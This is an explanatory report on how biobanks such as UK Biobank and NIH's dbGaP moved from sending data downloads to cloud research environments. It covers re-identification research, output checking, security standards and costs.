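# From data downloads to cloud research environments in biobanks, and the parallel choice for AI model weights

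## What a biobank shares and the two ways of sharing it

A biobank is a collection of biological samples and health data from many volunteers, which an institution keeps for research. Volunteers typically give blood or saliva, answer questions about how they live, and agree to let researchers follow their health for years. Scientists use these collections to look for the causes of disease. In the early 2010s, biobanks usually shared data by sending outside researchers a copy. Many now keep the data on a cloud platform and require researchers to work there. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice over model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on their own computers and let outsiders use the model remotely.

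The British charity UK Biobank runs one of the most widely used collections. After participant records appeared for sale online in April 2026, its board set up an Oversight Committee, whose report describes how the collection began (UK Biobank, 2026). The charity recruited 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010, who visited assessment centres, gave samples and measurements, and agreed that researchers anywhere in the world could use their data for health research in the public interest. UK Biobank offers eight types of data, from questionnaires and healthcare records to environmental data. It has genome sequences for all 500,000 participants, images of 100,000 and protein measurements for 54,000. Since the collection opened to researchers in 2012, UK Biobank has counted more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers that use it.

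Arguments about access to biobanks are mostly about data, because a blood sample gets used up, but anyone who holds the data a laboratory has read from it can copy them at almost no cost.

### Records and results

Participant-level data have a separate record for each person. An example is a table with half a million rows, one per volunteer, and columns for age, blood pressure, diagnoses and the DNA letters at particular positions in the genome. To de-identify the data, the biobank removes names and other direct identifiers, but each row still describes one person.

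UK Biobank removes names, addresses, dates of birth and National Health Service (NHS) numbers from the data it shares. It also withholds rare occupations and unedited free text, and by default it blurs the faces in brain scans. Researchers who ask for home locations normally get nothing finer than a one-kilometre square or a small census area. Where few people live, the limit is normally a ten-kilometre square.

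Someone who already knows enough about a participant may still find the matching row. Jefferson and Smith (2026), in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, an article for Health Data Research UK, warn that this can happen especially when someone combines the records with other data. UK Biobank acknowledges that a genome sequence is unique to its owner but considers the practical risk relatively small, since an attacker would need a second, comparable sequence that also identifies the person. That argument depends on such sequences being hard to get, and UK Biobank advises participants to be careful about joining other large genetic databases. It knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without their cooperation, but its committee found a lack of hard evidence on the size of the risk and proposed commissioning outside research.

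Summary statistics are results computed over many people, such as an average, a count or the strength of the link between a gene variant and a disease. They are much safer to share, though a count of one still describes one person. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to suppress very small numbers and round to a base of at least five. On public websites for browsing results, each cell should cover at least 100 participants. A 2015 policy at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, even let its scientists treat genome-wide summary statistics from a large population as open data.

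Researchers also produce files that look like results but are still participant-level data. For example, a team might compute a heart-risk score for every participant. The scores are new, but the file still has one row per person. UK Biobank makes the same distinction when a project ends. Teams must return any individual-level data they have derived, but they don't have to return summaries. Trained AI models are harder to classify. UK Biobank's committee saw a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt a model trained on participant records to reproduce them.

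### Sending the data out or bringing the researcher in

Under the download model, approved researchers receive their own copy of the data under contract. UK Biobank worked this way from 2012. A research institution first had to show that it had a record of health research and was based in a country not under UK, US or EU sanctions, and staff ran background checks on each researcher. The team then submitted an application summarising the planned study and the data it wanted, and an Access Committee reviewed the project. After approval, the institution signed a material transfer agreement, a contract in which it promised to keep the data secure, use them only for the approved research, pass them to nobody else and delete them when the project ended, normally after three years.

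Then the researchers downloaded the files. From that day, the data was stored and analyzed on the institution's computers, and the team already had all the data it was going to get. UK Biobank followed the project through paperwork. It compared publications with the approved plan, and each institution filed an annual report attesting that it was keeping to the contract. UK Biobank describes these declarations as a "real-time mechanism" for oversight, which is a generous description of yearly self-reporting.

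A trusted research environment, which the NHS calls a secure data environment, is a controlled computing platform where researchers analyse data without taking the data away. Researchers apply and are approved much as before, but they get an account instead of a file. They log in and run programs on the platform's servers, where the data stay. The UK Health Data Research Alliance's *TRE Green Paper* says that researchers "bring analysis algorithms to the data". Anything they want to export has to go out through the platform.

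Under *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022), a UK government policy for England, the operator of such a platform controls who becomes a user, which data each user can reach, what users do with the data inside, and what they take out. Operators must check everything before it leaves, including code and tools, and researchers need the operator's approval to bring anything in.

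The arrangement gives researchers somewhat less freedom, and a platform can fall short of what they need. Under UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions*, a team may ask to work elsewhere if the platform lacks the necessary software, the cloud bill is prohibitive, or the analysis needs more computing power than the platform can supply.

### The Five Safes

British data holders usually describe their mix of protections with a framework called the Five Safes. It began in 2003 at the UK's Office for National Statistics, to describe a secure laboratory where researchers analysed confidential statistics. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes* (2016), present it as five questions about any system of data access. Our Future Health, a British programme that collects health data from volunteers, describes real controls that correspond to these questions in *The 5 principles that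 keep our volunteers’ data safe* (2026). UK LLC, a platform for data from long-running British population studies, does the same in *The Five Safes Framework*.

| Dimension | Question | One concrete control |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Will the researchers use the data properly? | Our Future Health checks each researcher's credentials and requires training in data governance |
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | An independent board, with volunteers among its members, reviews every application to Our Future Health |
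| Safe settings | Does the place of access limit unauthorised use? | Our Future Health's researchers can work only inside an accredited trusted research environment |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves reveal someone? | UK LLC leaves out free text and, within England, any location smaller than a region |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal someone? | A member of Our Future Health's staff reviews every file before it leaves |

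Desai and colleagues treat each of the Five Safes as a scale and judge a system by all five together. The Five Safes website works through some examples. If anyone may download a file, the holder has no control over its use, so all the protection has to come from anonymising the data. A trusted research environment can hold very detailed data because the other four controls are strong. A licensed download falls between them. The licence restrains researchers, but they are sometimes careless or forgetful, so the holder should still build a lot of protection into the file.

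UK Biobank also uses the framework, but interprets its terms broadly. It lists its material transfer agreement, which has strict security requirements, under "safe settings" and its review of researchers' publications under "safe outputs". Neither controls the movement of files. The agreement governs a copy that has already left UK Biobank, and a reviewer reading a journal article will not notice a table that someone has saved on a laptop. UK Biobank did coarsen or drop some fields, but it still sent out a detailed record for each person, including genetic data. It says in its defence that the software and computing behind today's secure environments were not available in 2012. That is probably true for genetic data and a worldwide user base, but the statistics office had been running its secure laboratory for nearly a decade by then.

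### Three designs, by what can leave

In March 2026, the campaign group medConfidential objected in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that UK Biobank was claiming to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking", and that nobody independent had assessed the claim. An output check is a review, by people or software, of every file before it leaves the environment. Many operators call the system that does this an airlock.

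Since platforms with and without an airlock go by the same name, it helps to sort them by what can get out:

- Download: the data themselves leave, as a copy for each approved project.
- Unchecked export: researchers cannot copy out the original data, but they can take away any file they have made, and nobody looks inside it first.
- Checked export: only results that pass an output check leave.

The sections that follow sort each platform by this distinction.

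UK Biobank's own Research Analysis Platform (UKB-RAP) was an unchecked-export platform from mid-2024 until it closed in April 2026, apart from some exemptions that still allowed downloads. Its written rule, as strict as any other platform's, allowed researchers to download only summary results and no individual-level data, not even variables they had generated on the platform. The software blocked downloads of the data as UK Biobank supplied them, but it let researchers take out files they had generated, because otherwise they could not have taken out their results. UK Biobank relied on researchers' promise to follow the rule where the software did not enforce it.

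Our Future Health uses checked export. A researcher submits a request, and a reviewer examines the file and checks whether the findings match the approved study's aims. The programme's technology chief admits that the process can frustrate researchers. The University of Dundee's *The Five Safes Framework for Trusted Research Environments (TREs)* likewise allows only summary data to leave, after staff review. The review also covers AI models that researchers have trained inside the environment. Jefferson and Smith count around 100 secure environments for health data in the UK and report that the vast majority check outputs by hand.

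### One study under both models

Suppose a university team wants to find gene variants linked to gout. The standard method is a genome-wide association study. For each of several million positions where people's DNA commonly differs, the team counts how many copies of a given variant each participant carries: 0, 1 or 2. Call that number g. The team then fits a model of the probability p that a participant has gout:

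log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·g + terms for age, sex and ancestry

Each extra copy of the variant multiplies the odds of gout by eᵇ, so the variant makes no difference if b is zero and raises the odds if b is positive. The team repeats the fit at every position. With so many tests, some variants will look important by chance, so geneticists usually require a p-value (the probability of a link that strong arising by chance) below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is the standard threshold of 0.05 divided by a million.

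The analysis takes half a million rows of participant-level genotypes and diagnoses and produces a table with one row per variant, giving the estimate of b, its margin of error and the p-value. Because no row belongs to a person, a checked environment can release this scientific result, and the team gets the same table under either model. The models differ in where everything else ends up.

| Stage | Download model | Checked environment |
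|---|---|---|
| Application | Only the biobank holds the data, and it can refuse | The same |
| Access begins | The university holds a full copy, and partner institutions may hold their own under separate contracts | Only the biobank and its cloud contractor hold the data; the team has accounts that the biobank can suspend |
| Analysis | Working files and backups build up on university computers, out of the biobank's sight | Working files stay on the platform, where the biobank can monitor activity and stop it |
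| Results | The team sends them to a journal, and the biobank reads the paper later | A reviewer sees the table first and can refuse to release it |
| Project end | The team must delete its copies; the biobank can ask for confirmation and carry out an audit | The biobank closes the accounts; only the released table remains outside |

Nobody can read several million rows one by one, but a reviewer or a program can check that the file is formatted as a variant table, that no column contains participant identifiers, and that each row is based on enough people. The last check matters because if only one patient in the study carries a rare variant, the row for that variant comes close to being that patient's record.

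Under unchecked export, the gout study runs as it would in the checked environment until the team wants to export its results. A researcher could then alter the participant table slightly, rename it and export it as if it were the variant table. UK Biobank believes this is roughly how the records in the 2026 leak got out. The company that ran its platform watched for unusual downloads, but its alerts came after a copy had already left.

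The two models also differ when a volunteer withdraws from the study. On a platform, the biobank can delete the person's row from the single copy that everyone uses. Under the download model, it has to ask every team to edit its own files, and it cannot be sure that they have edited every backup. No design lets the biobank recall a variant table once it is public, and an output check does not stop a researcher from photographing the screen.

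## Sending copies to researchers, 2006 to 2019

In 2006 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, set up the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), an archive for genetic data. A genotype is the set of DNA variants a person carries, and a phenotype is something observable about that person, such as blood pressure or a diagnosis. Research teams deposit data from their studies in dbGaP, which doesn't recruit volunteers itself, and other scientists apply for copies.

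Geneticists had earlier put DNA data on open websites after removing names. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* connects the move to controlled access with a 2004 result by Lin and colleagues, who showed that as few as 30 to 80 variants can single out one person. When NIH set the rules for genome-wide association studies in its *Policy for Sharing of Data* (2007), it thought that identifying people from raw genetic and health data was already feasible and getting easier.

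NIH therefore let anyone read the archive's study descriptions and, at first, download summary statistics, but it released participant-level data only to researchers whose applications it had approved.

### From request to deletion at dbGaP

Before depositing data with NIH, an institution de-identified them by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and exact dates, and giving each record a random code. The institution kept the key to the codes, so NIH could not use them to identify participants. An ethics or privacy board also had to confirm that sharing the data was consistent with what participants had agreed to.

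A scientist requesting data wrote a short description of the planned research and signed a Data Use Certification, which served the same purpose as UK Biobank's material transfer agreement. An official of the scientist's institution also signed, so the terms bound the institution as well as the laboratory. A data access committee then reviewed the request. Under NIH's *Data Access Committees (DACs) Charge and Roster* (2008), its members were senior federal employees with expertise in science, bioethics and research on people, and outside consultants could advise but not vote. The committee considered whether the proposed use was scientifically and ethically appropriate and whether it fitted the participants' consent. If volunteers had agreed only to research on one disease, the committee had to turn down a request to study another.

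Obtaining data from dbGaP could take months. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* reports a survey that included 80 researchers who had obtained dbGaP data. On their first attempt, 30 of them received the data in less than three months and another 30 in three to four months.

After approval, the researchers downloaded the files to machines that NIH did not own and could not see. In *Security Best Practices* (2007), NIH told them to put the data on a secure computer, keep servers behind a firewall, encrypt laptops and keep track of every copy. It also told them to treat a disc or memory stick holding the data "as though it were cash". The guidance included long checklists for setting up Windows, Linux and Mac machines.

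Under the certification's core terms, published in May 2008 (NIH 2008), researchers promised to use the data only for the approved project, keep them confidential, and not sell them or try to identify anyone. They could share the data only with colleagues at their own institution who were named in the request. A collaborator at another university had to apply separately. Researchers also had to send NIH an annual progress report and destroy the data when their approval expired, or earlier if NIH asked.

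NIH's *Model Data Use Certification Agreement* (2015) later spelled out these duties in more detail. Access lasted one year, and before it ended the lead scientist had to renew the project or close it. Closing it meant destroying every copy, including any new files that still had information on individuals, except data that publication practices, university policy or the law required the team to keep. The university's signing official had to confirm the destruction. Scientists who changed jobs had to close the project, have the old university destroy its copies, and apply again from the new one. If data leaked, the team had 24 hours to tell the committee and three more working days to send a written report.

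dbGaP still offered downloads through its website in January 2019, although by then NIH had begun to move data to cloud platforms.

### The 2008 study of pooled DNA

The open part of dbGaP depended on an assumption that turned out to be wrong in August 2008. Most geneticists had believed that a frequency computed over hundreds of people would not reveal any individual among them.

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, were working on a problem in forensics. Many people leave DNA on a door handle, and an investigator may want to know whether one particular person did. The team's method needs that person's own genotype, the frequencies of variants in the mixture, and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. At each position in the genome it uses three numbers:

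- Y, the frequency of the variant in the person: 0, 0.5 or 1, for zero, one or two copies
- M, its frequency in the mixture
- Pop, its frequency in the reference population

The method then compares two distances:

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

D is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. A positive D at any one position is almost no evidence that the person is in the mixture. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 50% in a pool of 1,000 people. Adding a person with two copies raises the frequency to 50.05%. By chance alone, the frequency in a group of 1,000 typically differs from the population's by about one percentage point, roughly twenty times the change caused by adding that person.

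But chance differences go in both directions and mostly cancel out over many positions, while each person in the pool pulls the frequencies towards their own genotype everywhere. The method averages D over all s positions and compares the average with its expected random error:

T = mean(D) / (SD(D) / √s)

SD(D) is the standard deviation of D across positions. T should be near zero if the person is not in the pool, but it grows with the square root of the number of positions if they are. By 2008, a single chip could read half a million positions.

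Homer and colleagues first ran simulations with the genotypes of 1,423 people from a British study. With 10,000 to 50,000 positions, they could detect people who made up between 10% and 0.1% of a pool. They then pooled real DNA from groups of 41 and 47 people, and diluted some pools with DNA from 184 others until each person in the original group contributed about 0.2%. In every mixture of more than 40 people, the method identified everyone who was present, with no false positives. In mixtures of two people it also flagged close relatives, so a parent's genotype could be enough to show that a son or daughter was in the sample.

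Detecting a person's DNA in a physical mixture is harder than detecting their data in a published table of frequencies, because the laboratory has to measure the mixture's frequencies with instruments that add noise. Homer and colleagues concluded that summary statistics from association studies do not fully hide who took part.

NIH (2008) described the method's limits in a fact sheet. An attacker would need the target's genotype at at least 10,000 positions, which few people outside research could obtain, and a match would show only that the target was in a particular group. NIH knew of no case in which anyone had used the method against its data. These were fair points, but an association study compares patients with healthy people, so anyone who found the target in the patient group would learn the diagnosis.

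One person is harder to detect in a larger study. Each person's effect on the frequencies shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of people, while chance variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. T therefore grows roughly in line with √(s/N), so a pool 500 times as large requires about 500 times as many positions for the same confidence. If 50,000 positions are enough for a pool of 1,000, a pool of 500,000 would require 25 million, more than the several million that a typical association study tests. This fits the Wellcome Sanger Institute's later decision to treat statistics from large populations as open data. Many studies in 2008, however, had only a few thousand participants.

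On 25 August 2008, four days before the paper was published, NIH removed the summary files of individual association studies, including genotype counts and p-values, from the open part of dbGaP and from a similar database at the National Cancer Institute. Researchers could still get the files, but they had to apply and make the same promises as for participant-level data. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in Britain and the Broad Institute in Boston also took down their public files.

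Geneticists disagreed about whether withdrawing the files was sensible. A year later, *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) set out five views on the decision, and the journal's editors wrote that reactions covered the full range of opinion. NIH could not take back any copies downloaded while the files were public, and journals and other websites had published similar figures. *Temporal Trends in Results Availability from Genome-Wide Association Studies* counts seven studies that went much further and at some point made individual participants' genotypes freely available, four of them without even a minimal application.

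### UK Biobank's model from 2012

UK Biobank opened to researchers four years later with much the same arrangement of vetting, contract, download and deletion. It offered universities and companies around the world the same non-negotiable contract.

Access to UK Biobank was simpler in some ways than access to dbGaP. UK Biobank held one large study with one form of consent, while each of dbGaP's many studies could have its own limits on use. UK Biobank's general ethics approval also covered the research teams, whereas American universities differed on whether dbGaP users needed their own review. In the survey of dbGaP users, 16% had needed a full ethics review, 38% had needed a quicker one, and most of the rest had needed none. UK Biobank also let other researchers use the derived data that teams returned. At the end of a project, its staff checked whether each paper's authors included the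 people registered to use the data.

At first, UK Biobank gave each team only the data it needed for a question stated in advance, which it called a "hypothesis-testing" approach. A team asking whether heavy drinkers get more gout would receive the fields on alcohol, gout and a few other factors such as age and weight, but not brain scans or records of depression.

That changed in 2016 and 2017, when UK Biobank had genotype data to share. Researchers could search the whole genome without a particular gene in mind, or start from one variant and look for links to hundreds of diseases. Because it is hard to say in advance which data fields such work will need, the Access Committee accepted "hypothesis-generating" projects and let teams explore broad datasets. Applications from abroad rose substantially, above all from the United States. UK Biobank wanted this wider use, and in 2019 a meeting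 took place in Beijing to encourage Chinese researchers to apply.

UK Biobank still sent the files as downloads. Broad datasets made each copy more useful, but also more revealing if it leaked. They also weakened the rule about approved purposes. A team with only the alcohol and gout fields could study little else, but a team with a broad dataset could start on another topic without asking, and UK Biobank would probably find out only when a paper appeared. Its Oversight Committee later listed such use, which included both health research and other work, among its risks.

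### The case for downloads

For most of this period, UK Biobank had no obvious alternative, since nobody offered a mature platform for genetic data on that scale.

Universities already had the necessary computers. In its 2007 security guidance, NIH assumed that recipients might spread the data over a computing cluster. Once a university had paid for a cluster, another analysis cost little, whereas rented platforms charge for every hour of computing and every month of storage. Downloads also cost the data holder little, since each recipient paid for its own storage, computing and security.

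Researchers could also use any software they liked on their own machines, including programs they had written themselves. This mattered most in fields with specialised tools. When UK Biobank stopped routine downloads in 2024, researchers abroad who worked on its images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank created exemptions.

Combining datasets was also easy. A team studying gout could put UK Biobank's records, several dbGaP studies and its own hospital's patients on one computer and analyse them together, as long as each contract allowed it. This is valuable in genetics because many variants have small effects that no single study is large enough to detect. NIH's reasons for broad and rapid access included comparison across studies and the high cost of producing the data. Homer and colleagues had shown that summaries gave incomplete protection, so they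 wanted better ways to share individual genotypes confidentially, which would allow stronger joint analyses.

These were good reasons, and the papers based on UK Biobank's downloads support them. The weakness was that everything after the download depended on recipients keeping their promises.

### Enforcing a contract after the copy has left

A data holder's main threat was to refuse further data. If a team broke its agreement, NIH could cut off its access to every controlled dataset and bar its members and collaborators from applying again. UK Biobank could suspend an institution that failed to file its annual report. Losing access is a serious penalty for a genetics laboratory that depends on such data, but it matters much less to a team that has finished its project and wants no more data, or to a student who has left with a copy.

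The official record at dbGaP shows few violations. NIH's *Genomic Data Sharing* reports nearly 21,000 approved requests from more than 3,300 investigators in 46 countries, and 27 reported violations. By July 2018 the number of violations had reached 38, according to NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018). Some of these were mistakes by the institutions that deposited data, so fewer than 38 known violations were by recipients.

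However, these are only the violations that NIH heard about. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the confirmed violations from July 2018 to May 2024 and found that NIH had learned of them from researchers' progress updates, self-reports, or whistleblowers. NIH had no procedures for comprehensively monitoring whether researchers followed the rules. A team that secretly broke the rules and reported no violations would not be counted, so the low figure is little evidence of how often this happened.

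One case on NIH's list shows that copies already sent out can be destroyed under a contract when people cooperate. A research institution had deposited the data of a participant who had withdrawn from its study, and 49 approved users downloaded the dataset before the institution noticed. NIH asked all 49 to destroy their copies and any analyses made with them, and confirmed that they had. This went beyond NIH's 2007 rules, under which a participant who withdrew could have the record removed from future releases, but NIH would not retrieve data it had already sent out.

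Even then, the data holder had only the recipients' word that the data had been deleted. A data holder can't inspect every disc and backup in a university, and the signing official who certifies the deletion usually can't either. NIH's standards for deletion also weren't very demanding at first. The 2007 guidance recommended using a program that overwrites the files, but the minimum standard was to delete them and empty the recycle bin, which usually leaves the data recoverable.

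UK Biobank had more trouble getting institutions even to confirm that they had deleted the data. According to its Oversight Committee, more than 4,000 projects involving tens of thousands of researchers had received downloads by mid-2024. In 2026, about 700 institutions whose contracts had run out had still not confirmed deletion. Many of them may have deleted the files and ignored the reminders, but UK Biobank could not tell which. Its contract allowed it to audit them, and the committee recommended that it check a selection based on risk.

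A contract also binds only those who sign it. Journals commonly ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers uploaded participant data with it by mistake, mostly to the code-sharing site GitHub. UK Biobank could demand that its own researcher take the file down, but it had no agreement with outsiders who had already copied it, and often couldn't tell whether anyone had.

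## NIH moves data to the cloud and the rules on copies change, 2014 to 2026

When NIH (2014) issued its Genomic Data Sharing Policy in August 2014, researchers with controlled data from dbGaP could not put them on a commercial cloud, where customers rent storage and computing from a company such as Google or Amazon. Seven months later, NIH's *Notice for Use of Cloud Computing Services for Storage and Analysis* (2015) lifted that restriction and let researchers ask for permission in their dbGaP application. They had to name the cloud company and describe how the project would use its services. NIH explained that cloud security had improved and that genetic datasets had become larger and more complex. The university, not the cloud company, was responsible for any failure to oversee the data properly.

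Vivien Bonazzi of NIH called the change "one small step for the NIH, one giant leap forward for the community", according to the cloud operator Seven Bridges. The change did little to increase control of the data, because each team still made its own copy. When a university moved its dbGaP files from a campus cluster to rented computers, NIH still could not see what happened to them.

The National Cancer Institute (NCI), which is part of NIH, went further with its Cloud Pilots. *Inverting the model of genomics data sharing* (Schatz, Philippakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the three platforms that the programme supported, which offered cancer datasets together with analysis tools and computing power. Researchers could start work without first moving the data, but they did not have to work that way. NCI now tells users of NIH's genetic data to make sure that their institute's own computers,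 or any outside ones they use, meet NIH's security standard, so it still expects some of them to hold data at their own institutes.

### The argument for one shared copy

In 2018 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), another part of NIH, funded the Broad Institute and Johns Hopkins University to create AnVIL, a cloud platform for genetic research (NHGRI, 2022). Schatz and colleagues, who built it, argued that researchers could not keep copying datasets between universities.

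Schatz and colleagues were mainly concerned about the size of the data. The files of the 1000 Genomes Project, which cover 3,202 genomes, take up 73 terabytes, and Schatz and colleagues estimated that a university with a typical internet connection would need several days to copy them. A release from TOPMed, an NIH programme on heart, lung and blood diseases, had 53,831 genomes and took up about 2,000 terabytes, which would take weeks or months to copy. A connection that carries a steady gigabit per second moves about 11 terabytes a day, so copying the smaller collection would take about a week and the larger one about six months.

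Each university also had to buy storage for its copy and maintain much the same software as the others. If two groups used different versions of a file or a program without noticing, their results could be wrong. Schatz and colleagues therefore proposed to "invert" the arrangement by keeping one copy in the cloud and having researchers connect to it. A team could rent hundreds of processors for a day, whereas a campus cluster might have only a few dozen to spare.

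Security came last in their list of advantages. A central operator can log access and look for intruders in more detail than the staff of a small university cluster usually can. AnVIL's operators do both, and outside analysts audit the platform periodically. But its builders mainly wanted to spare researchers a slow and expensive download, so they had little reason to stop people from downloading the data if they still wanted to.

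By the time of the paper, AnVIL held data from more than 280,000 genomes, and more than 15,000 people had used the platform. Far fewer seem to have run analyses there, since Schatz and colleagues report just over 1,950 users for computation up to August 2021. AnVIL and three similar NIH platforms together held almost 8,000 terabytes.

### From dbGaP approval to a running analysis

Suppose the gout team wants to use data from eMERGE, a network that combines genetic data with electronic medical records. Anyone can browse AnVIL's catalogue, but it shows only summaries of each dataset. To open the records, the team applies through dbGaP, as it would for a download. Cliffe writes in the user guide *Finding and using AnVIL data* that all requests for AnVIL data go through dbGaP.

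After the committee approves the request, the team's scientists sign in through NIH's Researcher Auth Service, a login system that several NIH platforms share. The service uses a digital "passport", in a format designed by the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, that shows each platform which datasets a person may open. AnVIL can open the eMERGE files for an approved scientist but refuse them a dataset that needs a separate approval. The service also logs access automatically. When an approval ends, a platform can block access to the files.

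The team next uses AnVIL's Data Explorer to pick the participants and files it wants, then sends the selection to a workspace in Terra, the system that runs most of AnVIL's analyses. A workspace is a shared online area with its own storage, tables and tools. The selection arrives as a table of links to the files, so the platform doesn't have to copy thousands of genomes for each new project. AnVIL requires users to mark a workspace as protected if it contains NIH data. They can also restrict it to a named group, which AnVIL strongly recommends but does not require for controlled data.

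For large computations, the team writes or borrows a workflow, a set of instructions that Terra runs on many rented machines at once. A workflow could test each genetic variant for a link with gout and save the results in the workspace. The scientists could then examine the results in a notebook, a web page where they write code and see tables and charts beside it.

### Who pays for storage, computing and transfer

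The team has to set up a billing account before it starts. It pays nothing to store AnVIL's shared copy of the data. If the team works in the same Google region as the data, reading the data costs less than a penny per 10,000 operations, according to Cliffe. The team pays Google's normal storage price for any files it copies into its own workspace.

Computing is the larger expense. Schatz and colleagues reported that AnVIL could find the variants in one person's raw sequence data in less than a day, for less than $5. A thousand genomes would take about as long, because the platform would use more machines, but would cost up to $5,000.

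Google charges for data that leave its cloud, and NHGRI requires the user who downloads them to pay. UC Santa Cruz's *AnVIL makes groundbreaking genomic datasets available on AWS for free* gives the example of a 200-terabyte collection that could cost well over $15,000 to download. At $75 per terabyte, the minimum implied by that example, downloading the 73 terabytes of the 1000 Genomes Project would cost about $5,500.

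That collection and others like it are open to everyone, so the fee protected no one's privacy and kept smaller laboratories away from public data. In April 2026 the AnVIL team put a second copy of its open datasets on Amazon's cloud, where anyone can download them for free. The change did not cover controlled data.

### Participant-level downloads from each platform

AnVIL's approved users may still download participant-level data. Cliffe recommends analysis in the cloud but says researchers may move the data to their institution's systems if they pay Google's fee. The Data Explorer produces a list of the chosen files for this purpose, and AnVIL's *Choose Export Method* includes controlled files in the list. AnVIL therefore still follows the download model, although it gives researchers good reasons not to download. A downloaded copy falls under the same dbGaP agreement as any other, and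 the institution must meet NIH's security standard.

BioData Catalyst, the platform of NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, had a stricter rule from its early days. Its *Data Upload & Download Policy & Recommendations For Users* (2020), which the platform posted for comment, prohibited users from downloading any controlled data on individuals. Users could download results of the kind they would publish in a journal, but the platform encouraged them to keep even those on the platform.

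BioData Catalyst acknowledged that its systems did not block the downloads the rule forbade, and it made users responsible for complying. It logged every download and reviewed the logs regularly, but it had no technical means of tracking how a user had transformed a dataset. Any review came after the file had been downloaded, as on UK Biobank's later platform. The rule covered only downloads made through BioData Catalyst.

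So the two platforms share some software but had opposite rules on copies, and under either rule a determined user could take one. An operator that moves data to a cloud still has to decide whether to forbid copies, and then whether to build something that blocks them. NIH's All of Us programme chose to forbid them, and its *Large Download Requests* warns researchers that the programme will deny any request to download participant-level data.

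### The security standard of 2025

NIH continued to release copies of data, so it tried to make the places that received them safer. Its 2007 guidance had made recommendations about firewalls, laptops and memory sticks. NIH (2024) required everyone who held controlled data to follow NIST SP 800-171, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology standard for companies and universities that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. Universities had encountered the standard mostly in defence and space contracts.

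The version that most universities knew has 110 requirements in 14 groups. They include rules on who can log in, how the institution encrypts data, how it finds weaknesses in its software and what it does after a break-in. NIH also accepts a newer version, and institutions outside the United States can instead use the international standard ISO 27001.

The rule took effect on 25 January 2025 for 20 NIH repositories of genetic data, including dbGaP. It reached universities gradually, as they made new requests or renewed old ones. It applied even to projects that NIH didn't fund, as the University of Michigan's *ATTENTION* told researchers there. It also covered files that researchers derived from the data, such as lists of each participant's variants.

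To show compliance, the lead scientist and a university official tick a box in the dbGaP application. NIH explained what this meant at two online seminars, and the University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025) records the answers. The university assesses its own systems, and no outside auditor checks the result. If the systems fall short, the university can still get the data by writing a plan to fix the gaps, which it doesn't have to send to NIH.

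The standard is much more specific than the old advice, and a false statement can bring penalties. But NIH still relies mainly on universities for information about their computers, and GAO had criticised this reliance on what researchers report. A secure system also does little to stop authorised researchers from publishing participant records by mistake.

NIH then widened the rule, announcing in September 2025 that all its controlled-access repositories would have to follow common standards, in stages up to 25 February 2026 (NIH, 2025). According to USC's *NIH Security Best Practices for Users of NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026), the security standard covered every download from those repositories from that date, whether or not the data were genetic.

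The developers who build and maintain these systems also need access to the data. In April 2026 NIH updated its terms for developers to cover all its controlled-access repositories. Under NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), developers get access for two years at a time and have much the same duties as researchers to report breaches and destroy copies. Students and postdoctoral fellows cannot lead development work under these terms.

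### The bar on listed countries

On 2 April 2025 NIH announced that institutions in six countries would lose access to its controlled data on 4 April. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) lists China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. NIH was following a presidential order and a Justice Department rule meant to keep Americans' sensitive data from those countries' governments. Scientists at institutions in these countries lost access regardless of the quality of their project or the security of their computers.

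The ban covers both cloud platforms and downloads, but NIH can enforce it much more easily on a platform, where it can close a login within two days. The notice included no instructions for files that researchers in those countries had already downloaded.

The country rule depends on where a researcher's institution is, not on the researcher's nationality, so a Chinese citizen at an American university could still use the data under this notice. NIH also restricted the use of controlled data for generative AI models, as the University of Pittsburgh told its researchers.

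### Whether the rules push universities towards the platforms

The security standard makes a local copy more expensive to hold, while NIH's own platforms already meet it. Terra's *Are you compliant with NIH’s updated Genomic Data Sharing policy?* tells users of Terra and AnVIL that they are "already compliant". Terra has an interest in saying so, and it leaves out that NIH, at the seminars, also applied the standard to any workstation that accesses controlled data, though NIH emphasized data that researchers download and store.

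Some universities direct researchers to the platforms. The University of Southern California lists AnVIL and BioData Catalyst among the compliant options, along with its own service, and warns that setting one up can cost money and take several weeks.

But many large research universities have kept their own systems. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), an association of university computing centres, reports in *NIST SP 800-171* (2025) that more than half of its members upgraded computers they already used for protected medical data, while only some moved to a cloud. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* describes a local system in which researchers log in to a secure desktop and send analyses to a compliant cluster.

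Cost is the main reason. CASC cites several studies in which large-scale computing cost three to eight times as much in the cloud as on site. Its members run campus computers for a living, so they may be inclined to believe such studies. They are also not typical of small colleges. CASC collected figures on the cost of complying with the standard as well. The first two rows below come from a survey by COGR, an association of research universities. COGR classed members with less than $100 million in annual research spending as smaller. The other rows are federal estimates.

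| Cost of compliance | Smaller institutions | Larger institutions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computing | $12,500 | about $147,000 |
| Preparation and training | $7,400 | $65,555 |
| Self-assessment for three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Assessment by an outside firm | $104,670 | $117,768 |

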